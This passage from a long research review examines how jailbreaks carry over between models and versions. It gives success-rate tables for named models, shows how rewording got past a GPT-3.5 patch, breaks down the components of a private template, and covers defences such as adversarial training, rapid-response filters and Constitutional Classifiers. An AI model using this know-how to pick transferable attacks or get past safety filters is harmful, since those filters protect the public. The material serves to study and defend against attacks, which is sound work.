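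In these live attacks, the attacking model could adapt to each reply, so the curve doesn't directly predict how an old prompt will do. A fixed prompt can't adapt and will probably do worse. If so, jailbreaks that a weak model wrote years ago should rarely work unchanged on a far more capable one. They may still be useful as starting points, because an attacker can have a stronger open-weight model rewrite them.

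In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested fixed attacks more directly. Their program writes an invented conversation that leads up to a harmful request. They collected successful conversations from four open-weight models and replayed each one unchanged on the other three. A replay counted as a success if a judge scored the reply at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. This table lists the models from easiest to hardest to break, by average result across five kinds of attack.

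| Attack made on | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Attacks made for a harder model succeeded on an easier one 72% of the time on average, compared with 20% in the other direction. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues therefore recommend that testers use larger open-weight models to look for transferable attacks. The table only partly supports this, because an easy target is easy to attack whichever model the attack was made for. On Qwen3 8B, attacks from GPT-OSS-120B were the least successful of the three sets. The attacks that worked best on each GPT-OSS model came from the other GPT-OSS model, which suggests that how closely two models are related can matter as much as how hard the source model is to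 attack.

They also replayed 40 of the most successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B against hosted models, again without changes. The attacks worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 40 attacks, the margin of error on the 70% figures is about 14 percentage points. The gap between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but the two Claude models differ by only one successful attack.

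OpenAI made both GPT-OSS and GPT-5, so similarities between them might explain the high rate on GPT-5, but they wouldn't explain the equal rate on Google's model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for the low Claude figures. They saw only the final replies, so their test can't separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model.

### Why ordinary language carries over better

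*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than encoded jailbreaks. The study suggests that prompts in ordinary language act on representations that many models share, while encoded prompts exploit quirks of particular models. Encoded prompts also transfer less because weaker models have trouble decoding them.

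The same reasoning helps to explain why GCG strings transfer poorly. The search keeps whatever characters happen to work on the source model, and most of them have no meaning that would carry over to another model. A story or a false pretext works through its meaning, which any capable model has to be able to interpret to be useful. This also makes ordinary-language attacks harder to patch, because a company can block gibberish with little effect on its customers but can't stop its model from following stories without making it less useful.

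Some ordinary-language attacks, such as *ContextualJailbreak*'s invented conversations, have worked well on models other than the ones they were developed on. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that a character description developed on GPT-4o mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and 50% on Qwen2.5 14B. These figures probably overstate the number of successful attacks, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

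Readable text doesn't guarantee transfer. Meade and colleagues also got inconsistent results with AutoDAN, which searches for fluent prompts. Prompts developed on Vicuna did especially badly on the six models trained with preference optimisation. A program that improves a readable prompt against one model can still fit it too closely to that model. Yang and colleagues made gibberish transfer much better by changing the search objective. How someone developed the attack, and on which model, seems to matter as well as the kind of text it contains.

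### What a test on an open-weight model is worth

Many public collections record results for open-weight models, because anyone can test those cheaply. For someone attacking a hosted model, such a record is useful only if success on the open-weight model makes success on the hosted one more likely:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{works on target} \mid \text{worked on source})}{P(\text{works on target})}$$

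A lift of 1 means the record is no better than picking at random. Suppose one wording in ten works on the library's chatbot. If 40% of the wordings that work on the reader's home chatbot also work at the library, the lift is 4 and the reader needs an average of 2.5 tries instead of 10. If only 12% do, the lift is 1.2 and the reader still needs about eight tries.

Published studies rarely give both numbers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only their best attacks on GPT-5, so their results don't show how much worse a random selection would have done. They also don't report how many of the same requests GPT-5 would have answered without the invented conversation. The 70% success rate shows that those 40 conversations would have given an attacker a useful starting point, but not how much of that success came from testing them on GPT-OSS-120B first. The researchers have shared the full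 set only with the affected companies.

Results from easily attacked models are likely to be the least informative. Nearly every attack works on Vicuna, so a success there is little help in predicting which attacks would break a better-defended model. Ball and colleagues found that strings made on the more resistant of their two small models transferred better to the less resistant one than the other way around. But using a resistant model doesn't guarantee transfer, since Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from strings made on their six resistant models.

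Failures on an open-weight model can also be misleading. Ball and colleagues found strings that failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests. The attacks written as code or formal specifications almost never worked on GPT-OSS-120B but often broke GPT-5.1.

Even an attack that transfers perfectly between models still has to get past a hosted model's classifiers, which an experiment on a bare open-weight model doesn't test. Meade and colleagues mostly left closed models out of their analysis because they couldn't know which filters or recent patches were affecting the results. Records from open-weight models are therefore most useful against services that rely mainly on the model's own training.

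## Do old jailbreaks work on new model versions?

Jailbreak prompts written for one version of a model usually work much less well on the next, though a few work almost as well as before. The techniques behind the failed prompts often work again when combined in new ways, except against the best-defended models.

An old jailbreak can fail because the developer has patched that particular wording, trained the model to handle harmful requests better in general, or added a new filter. The library might train its chatbot to refuse one well-known message, train it to keep endings secret however readers ask, or leave it unchanged and have a separate program check every message. A reader can often get past a patch by rewording the message, but rewording helps much less if the chatbot has learned to recognize what the reader is asking for. A filter may cover only some subjects, so the reader may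 do better by asking about something else.

### The first patched prompts

Shen and colleagues tried some of their collected jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups and 129 from the smaller ones.

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain requests | Prompts from large groups | Prompts from smaller groups | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 100% |
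| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates hardly changed on the June version. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large groups (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. But three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. An attacker with the whole collection needs only one prompt that still works, and trying all 184 on eight requests each would take 1,472 queries.

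The success rate for plain requests is high because many of the questions were mild, such as requests for financial or legal advice, and it barely changed between versions. The success rate with old jailbreaks fell to 10.3%, far below the 41.6% for plain requests, so adding an old jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer it. If the jailbreaks had only stopped helping, the two rates should have been similar.

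Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 + 1, into the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. The model refused to answer those too. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves.

Rewording the prompts partly defeated this safeguard. Shen and colleagues used software to paraphrase them or add random typos, which raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best of the 55 prompts rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Beating a prompt's old success rate typically took fewer than ten rewordings. On average, however, even the reworded prompts did slightly worse than plain requests.

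### Old prompts against new ones

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared Shen and colleagues' prompts with freshly written ones on the same three versions. Takemoto tried 24 of the old prompts on each question and counted a success if any worked. The old prompts succeeded on 77.2% of questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The November figure is far above Shen and colleagues' 10.3% mainly because only one of the 24 prompts had to work.

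The fresh prompts came from a program that rewrites each question until the model answers it, with at most 25 tries. Their success rate stayed above 80% on all three versions. A patch against known wording has little to match in a new prompt. The difference was even clearer on a separate set of 50 harmful requests. Against the November version, the old prompts succeeded on 8% of them and the fresh ones on 80%. Repeated rewriting can change a question's meaning, though, so some of the successes may be answers to a milder question.

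*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same pattern from tests of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Nearly every attack became less successful after OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024 on February 16, 2024. The hand-written prompts and most of the encoded requests largely stopped working, while three programs that search for prompts, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP, remained fairly effective.

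GPT-4's default version, by comparison, stayed the same throughout, and Chu and colleagues saw only small declines in two of the attacks on it. Age alone evidently doesn't stop old jailbreaks from working. Their half-life, the time after which they have an even chance of having stopped working, depends largely on how often the developer changes the model or its filters. An old jailbreak can work indefinitely on a downloaded model that nobody updates.

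### Newer is not always safer

An update can also make a model easier to attack. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP against successive versions of several models. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted them better than the version before it or the one after it. Among the GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 resisted all three best, while the next one, from April, did worst against GPTFuzzer.

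The November version of GPT-3.5 had also become worse at ordinary work. It scored 18.9% on a standard test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, while the versions before and after it scored 74% and 87%. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems partly caused the drop, though they also noticed that this version was bad at following instructions about answer format. If they are right about the safety systems, OpenAI had a good reason to loosen them in the next version, which would have made some old attacks work again.

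These reversals are exceptions to a general improvement. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. However, larger models could be more vulnerable to sophisticated prompts because they are better at following them.

Some published jailbreaks keep working because developers don't fix them. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, tested a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models were still vulnerable to it. They then developed it into a broader jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tried. When they reported it, several companies didn't reply and others said it fell outside their bug bounty programmes. The paper gives no success rates and doesn't list the models, so we can't tell how much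 less effective the original method had become.

### One template on 23 models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article on jailbreak disclosure mentioned earlier. In September 2025 he was building a program that writes realistic examples of AI misbehaviour for training monitoring systems, and he realised that one of its prompts might also work as a jailbreak. Within two or three hours he had turned the prompt into a reusable template that worked reliably on one model. About three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He later found that other people had already published every technique in the template.

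Barton-Cooper has since tested the template on 23 models from seven developers, not including OpenAI. He used 179 requests about weapons and hacking, and counted a reply as a success only if an AI judge gave it a perfect score. He ran most models twice, once with little or no reasoning before the answer and once with a lot. The table shows 17 of the models, with older ones first in each family.

| Family | Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
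|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each | 0% each |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Kimi | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
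| | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | No reasoning mode |
| | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |

In most model families, the template worked less well on newer models. The largest drop came after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered all 179 requests. The three later Claude models answered none. By the rule of three, no successes in 179 tries means the template's true success rate on similar requests is probably below 1.7%.

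DeepSeek is the clear exception, as V4 Pro was as easy to jailbreak as V3.2. Release date is also a poor guide to how well different models from the same company resist jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to 83.8% of the requests when it used little reasoning, although the rate had already fallen to 56.4% with the older Gemini 3 Pro.

A jailbreak with a low overall success rate can still work very well in one domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 34.1% of all the requests, but it answered 26 of the 29 about hacking (90%), compared with 35 of the 150 on other subjects (23%). The hacking rate would pass the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak. Although the template had become less effective overall, this would make little difference to someone who wanted help with a cyberattack.

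Reasoning sometimes mattered as much as the version. Kimi K2.5 answered 99.4% of the requests without reasoning and less than a quarter with it. Kimi K3 answered a fifth without reasoning and none with it, and in at least 86% of its reasoning records it described the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. But reasoning made Grok 4 Fast and the Gemini 2.5 models more likely to give harmful answers. A fair comparison between versions therefore has to use the same reasoning setting. Comparing K2.5 without reasoning to K3 with it would attribute the whole drop from 99.4% to zero to the update, when some of it came from reasoning.

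The experiment doesn't measure how quickly a public prompt loses effectiveness, because Barton-Cooper kept the template private. He also began reporting it to developers in September 2025, and some of them fixed the problem, so a newer model may have resisted the template because its developer had been warned. Grok 4's developer may have strengthened the existing model. It was among the easiest to jailbreak in Barton-Cooper's first trials, in late 2025, but answered only 11.2% of the requests in the later test. The first trials were informal, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

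### The same attacks on consecutive versions

The AI Security Leaderboard allows a more controlled comparison. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, 2026, and their successors two weeks later, using the same 1,500 combinations of techniques both times. A difference between two versions is therefore unlikely to come from a change in the attacks.

Ten of the expert's 500 combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks in total on Grok 4.5. Someone who had collected working attacks on Grok 4.3 would have lost the biology ones but could probably have kept using many of the others.

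The search found no universal jailbreaks on the older or newer versions from Anthropic or OpenAI, which is good evidence that these companies' safeguards had not suddenly weakened between releases. It can't show whether the safeguards had improved, because nothing in the test had worked on the older versions either. Timm and colleagues say that current safeguards are much stronger than early ones and credit more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. This timing fits Barton-Cooper's results for Claude, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came before the classifiers.

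### Do techniques outlast prompts?

Many researchers believe that exact prompts become less effective on new models while the techniques in them keep working. The strongest support comes from comparing two tests of Grok 4.5. Barton-Cooper's template got only one harmful answer in 358 tries, and that answer was incomplete. Yet 385 of the expert's 500 combinations in the leaderboard test were universal jailbreaks on the same model. Both the template and the combinations relied mostly on published techniques. The tests used different requests and judges, but those differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

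Barton-Cooper's other tests suggest why a new combination can work where an old one fails. He divided the template into six components and removed them one at a time. Removing the most important one reduced the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another component made no difference on any model, and the other four each mattered on at least one. A developer that blocks one component may therefore stop the whole template on its own model, while the other components remain useful elsewhere. Barton-Cooper didn't repeat these tests on the newest models, and removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected the results.

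The techniques also seem to have become less effective against the best-defended models, since even new combinations of them produced no universal jailbreak in the leaderboard test. Old search methods have remained more effective, and old material seems to last longer the less it depends on exact wording. Tree search still got some answers from Fable 5 in Franco's tests, and the 2024 update to GPT-3.5 had much less effect on the search programs than on the hand-written prompts.

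The evidence is weaker on how quickly exact prompts lose effectiveness on current models. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote the public prompts before testing them, so their results can't show how well the originals would have worked. Measuring the difference directly would require running public prompts word for word on several successive model versions, alongside new prompts that use the same techniques. Shen and colleagues came close to this with their reworded prompts, but only on GPT-3.5.

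### Patch, training or filter?

Most of these studies show that an attack stopped working, but not why. The best evidence of a targeted patch comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It refused harmless questions inside old jailbreaks, answered plain requests as before, and became easier to jailbreak again after small changes in wording. Better general training would probably have changed its answers to plain requests too. However, Shen and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI had put the patch in the model or in a filter around it.

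Claude Opus 4.6 responded similarly to Barton-Cooper's template. It answered 15 of the 179 requests when he asked them plainly, mostly on the grounds that the information was public, but none when he put them in the template. This could be the result of a patch for that template or of a general tendency to refuse jailbreaks. Kimi K3 identified the template as a jailbreak in most of its reasoning, which suggests a general ability more than memorisation of one prompt. Rewording the template would be a better test than putting harmless questions in it. Rewording should defeat a narrow patch but make little difference to a model that can recognise jailbreaks in general, whereas either kind of model might refuse the harmless questions.

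To measure a filter's effect, researchers need to test the same model with and without it. Chu and colleagues did this with eight older models and several filters. One small filter, Prompt-Guard, cut the success rate to about zero for hand-written jailbreaks and nearly all the attacks that start from them. The success rate of TAP, an attack that doesn't start from old jailbreaks, fell only from 64% to 59%. A filter alone can therefore make a whole collection of old jailbreaks seem obsolete, even though the model is just as vulnerable without it.

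Outsiders can't switch off the filters on a hosted model, but blocked requests often return an empty reply, which gives some indication of when a filter stopped an attack. Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty replies to all 179 jailbreak attempts with high reasoning and to 114 of them without it, so filters clearly blocked many of these attempts. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned empty replies to about half of the requests, so filters and training may both have contributed to their 0% scores. Haiku 4.5 also scored 0% but gave no empty replies, which suggests that its training stopped the attacks, although a filter could also send a short refusal instead of an empty reply.

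The effects of training are easiest to see in open-weight models, because they often run without outside filters. Kimi's drop from 99.4% to 20.1% between K2.5 and K3, with reasoning off in both, is probably due mostly to changes in the model itself, which could include training specifically on this kind of jailbreak.

The evidence suggests that Grok 4.5 has a safeguard made specifically for biology, because better general training should have reduced the number of universal jailbreaks in more than one domain. Barton-Cooper also noticed that the visible parts of Grok's reasoning often mentioned a biology-risk flag just before it refused a biology question. A separate filter may have raised that flag, or Grok may have learned to produce it in training. The outermost filter blocked 30% to 41% of his requests when he sent them plainly but none of the same requests when he used his template, so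 either the model itself or a later check stopped the template.

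## How much do defenders gain from the same material?

Developers can download the same jailbreaks as attackers and use them to train the model, train the classifiers around it, or test a new version before releasing it. In the best published experiments, training on known jailbreaks cut the success of similar attacks by at least about 98% and barely affected harmless requests. The benefit is smaller against attacks that differ from the training examples.

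### Training the model itself

Jiang and colleagues used WildJailbreak to train copies of a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. They trained every copy in the table below on general instruction-following examples, with the refusals filtered out. They also trained one copy on 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, divided equally among plain harmful requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless versions of both. The first three columns of figures show how often each copy gave a harmful answer, and the last shows how often it refused a harmless prompt that looked like a jailbreak.

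| Safety data added | New machine-written jailbreaks | DAN prompts | Plain harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 67.7% | 27.3% | 66.0% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |

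The drop from 71.0% to 1.7% probably overstates the benefit, because Jiang and colleagues made the test jailbreaks the same way as the training ones. The DAN prompts, which ordinary users wrote, are a fairer test, and their success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The training did little harm to the model's general abilities. The model did slightly worse on one test of following instructions and better on another.

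The harmless examples were essential, so a list of attacks alone is poor training material. The copy trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes, and it was more vulnerable to the DAN prompts than the copy trained on all four types.

The older public data included Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks. Training a copy of the model on this data more than halved the success of DAN prompts but hardly affected the new jailbreaks, which would be expected if the model had mostly learned to recognise old wording. This copy also became slightly worse at refusing plain harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that many of the sample replies in the older data were not good enough to imitate, which may explain part of the difference.

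All these results come from a small, old model facing fixed prompts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. When they trained models on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

Public training data probably matters most to universities and small companies. Jiang and colleagues point out that the leading developers keep their safety training data private, even when they release the models. Those developers can also collect attacks from their own testers and customers.

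### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Developers can also wait for a new jailbreak to appear and then try to block everything like it, which is called rapid response. Suppose the library's staff find a message that got the ending of one novel. They ask a language model to describe the trick and write hundreds of similar messages about other novels. They then train the filter on these and on ordinary messages, so that it learns to recognise the trick and not just the original wording.

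In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six published attack methods, run with the public EasyJailbreak code. For each method, they gave the defence one successful example and generated 1,000 imitations. They used these to retrain Llama Guard 2, a small classifier that screened messages to three chat models, including GPT-4o.

New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants that the filter had not been trained on, such as requests in a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages, though this may be partly because it had been trained on messages from the same source as the harmless test messages.

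Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on only the original examples, each repeated many times, attacks and variants together succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 imitations per method, the rate was about 1.3%.

They also had a language model write rules that block specific text patterns. These rules worked well against attacks of the same kinds but much less well against the variants. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, also concludes that rules may fail against techniques that differ from known patterns, while trained classifiers generalise better.

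The experiment was easier for the defender than a real attack. The researchers fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep testing the updated filter until something got through. They also assumed the developer could recognise a jailbroken reply after the model had sent it, but on a live service, someone with a private jailbreak might go unnoticed for a long time. Even a fast response comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm, so the approach is best suited to misuse that takes many exchanges.

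More recent work makes the updates continuous. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for this after testing a newer Llama Guard model on 300 jailbreaks of kinds it had not seen. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors live traffic behind a small classifier. When the system confirms a new kind of jailbreak, or a harmful subject that the classifier misses, it produces an updated classifier. The paper follows six rounds of updates.

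*DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier on attacks from a program that keeps developing new ones, so training doesn't have to wait for real attacks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of the unsafe material in nine benchmarks. This supports the general idea of training on a changing supply of attacks, but it doesn't confirm the 240-fold reduction, because the benchmarks are fixed and don't measure how well a defense stops new attacks after seeing one example.

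### Starting from rules instead of attacks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely less on examples of past attacks. They start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The library's constitution might allow discussion of a novel's setting but not hints about the murderer. A language model without the usual safety training writes example questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Sharma and colleagues then vary these examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They train one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the reply as the model writes it.

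Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

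Old attacks gave participants little help against the classifiers. Participants tried many public techniques, including DAN, but the most successful submissions mostly reworded the questions to seem harmless or produced very long answers that scored well with the automated judge. None of the successful attacks used either of two well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

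The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version, designed only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These attempts used techniques and rewrites that Sharma and colleagues had left out of the training data, so the classifiers had learned to recognize more than the attacks they were trained on. But the later version wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set, so chemists would notice its errors much more than most users would.

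It is hard to tell how much the known attacks contributed. The prototype's training data included new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known ones, and Sharma and colleagues found that these helped. They left such attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the harmless examples from the same process were too similar to forbidden material and interfered with training. They still used known jailbreak techniques, among other methods, to vary the synthetic examples. Using more of these variations generally improved the classifiers, but the experiment did not separate jailbreak techniques from translation and paraphrase.

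The evidence for the harmless half of the constitution is clearer. Adding examples based on it improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues also warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack works on an unprotected model. Many public collections include untested prompts, so a developer would need to check them this way before using them.

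### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that testers found in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. They reused their existing type of input classifier, with no special training. The attack records were useful because they revealed a flaw in the design, and fixing it helped against many possible disguises.

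The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

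| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

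The security improvement is also uncertain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, too few for a precise comparison. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage version, and weaknesses turned up independently, testers would find one or none about half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time.

No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got either the two-stage version or the final system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty may therefore miss attacks that a better-equipped team can find.

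### Tests that go stale

Developers can also rerun old jailbreaks before each release to see whether an update has reopened a weakness. OpenAI's retesting of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this practice, called regression testing. Sharma and colleagues recommend it because a new classifier can improve overall while becoming much worse against one type of jailbreak.

Testing the whole system, and not just the classifier, also helps defenders. A software fault in Anthropic's prototype let through up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of text, after the classifier had flagged a reply. This made it seem that one bounty participant had found a universal jailbreak.

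A model that passes a public test may still be easy to jailbreak. Most benchmarks stay the same while attackers develop new techniques, and developers may end up training on the test prompts, deliberately or not. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, where a model improves on the attacks in the test but not on others. They recommend regular testing by people as well. They chose the best way to combine their own two classifiers using the same attacks they then used to report the result. This probably made little difference, since a simple average did almost as well.

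*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes renewing the test automatically. The researchers took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran public attack programs on four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of jailbreaks. They then selected 500 prompts, mainly by counting how many of the four models each one broke, and tried them on other models. The table shows the results for single-message prompts.

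| Test | Average success rate | Pairs of models it could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| DAN prompts | 27.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| 500 random prompts from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| 500 most successful prompts | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Most successful prompts for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Comparing 18.4% with 81.8% is not quite fair, because the HarmBench requests were plain and the new prompts were jailbreaks. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison, and the new test still did much better. But the hardest test was not the best at ranking models, because their scores bunch together when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. Choosing the best prompts for each request made the test somewhat easier but separated the models better.

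When Zhang and colleagues built a second test that shared no prompts with the first, only four of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order. A developer could therefore replace an outdated test and still get a similar ranking. But new prompts from the same attack programs may show little about a model trained to resist those programs. The method has to include new attack techniques as they appear, and Zhang and colleagues say it does not replace red-teaming.

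Attackers could use the same procedure. Selecting prompts by their success on the four small models raised the success rate on other models from 53.1% to 81.8%, a lift of about 1.5 as defined earlier for transfer.

### What decides the gain

A public jailbreak only helps the developers who use it. In *JailbreakRadar* (2025), the later version of their comparison of attacks, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested AIM, one of the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. It worked on essentially every question with DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and on essentially none with Llama 3 8B, though the prompt had been equally available to both developers. Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions without the prompt, so it had apparently learned to treat this kind of prompt as a warning sign.

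That protection was narrow. LAA, an automated search that starts from a hand-written seed prompt, succeeded on 88% of the questions to Llama 3. Chu and colleagues think the Prompt-Guard filter stops such attacks so well because attacks developed from known seeds tend to resemble one another. PAIR and TAP, which write more varied prompts without such seeds, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defences running. Learning from old jailbreaks seems to protect a model much better against attacks developed from them than against attacks written without them.

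How quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak matters because people can keep using it until then. If readers try a posted trick on the library's chatbot 50 times a day, they can make 100 attempts before a fix that takes two days, and more than 10,000 before one that takes seven months. One Reddit method still worked for Fire and colleagues when it was seven months old.

A fast fix that covers only the exact prompt achieves little if a few rewordings can defeat it, as they did on GPT-3.5. A filter that recognises the whole technique, like the one Peng and colleagues trained, forces the attacker to find a different technique or a variant that the filter misses. But adaptive attackers have beaten many defences tuned to known attacks, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress.

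## Do attacks get cheaper over time?

The best-defended models have become harder to break, even though people keep publishing jailbreaks. Attacks that once took experts such as Davies's team minutes can now take hours or weeks. But a given level of harmful help often becomes easy to get within a year, because by then an open-weight model can provide it.

### More jailbreaks, but a smaller share that work

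A simple model with invented numbers shows how a collection can keep growing while the number of working jailbreaks stays the same. Suppose that people publish *n* new methods after each release of a chatbot, and that each release blocks a share *d* of the methods that still worked. The number of working methods, *S*, then changes like this:

$$S_{\text{next}} = (1-d)\,S + n$$

*S* stops changing when each release blocks as many methods as people add, which happens at *S* = *n*/*d*. The table uses *n* = 10.

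| Share blocked per release | Releases | Methods published | Methods still working | Average tries to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 100 | 14 | 7 |
| 70% | 20 | 200 | 14 | 13 |
| 20% | 10 | 100 | 45 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 200 | 49 | 4 |

The 70% is close to the share of prompts from Shen and colleagues' large groups that largely stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The 20% is a guess at how quickly techniques, rather than exact wordings, fail.

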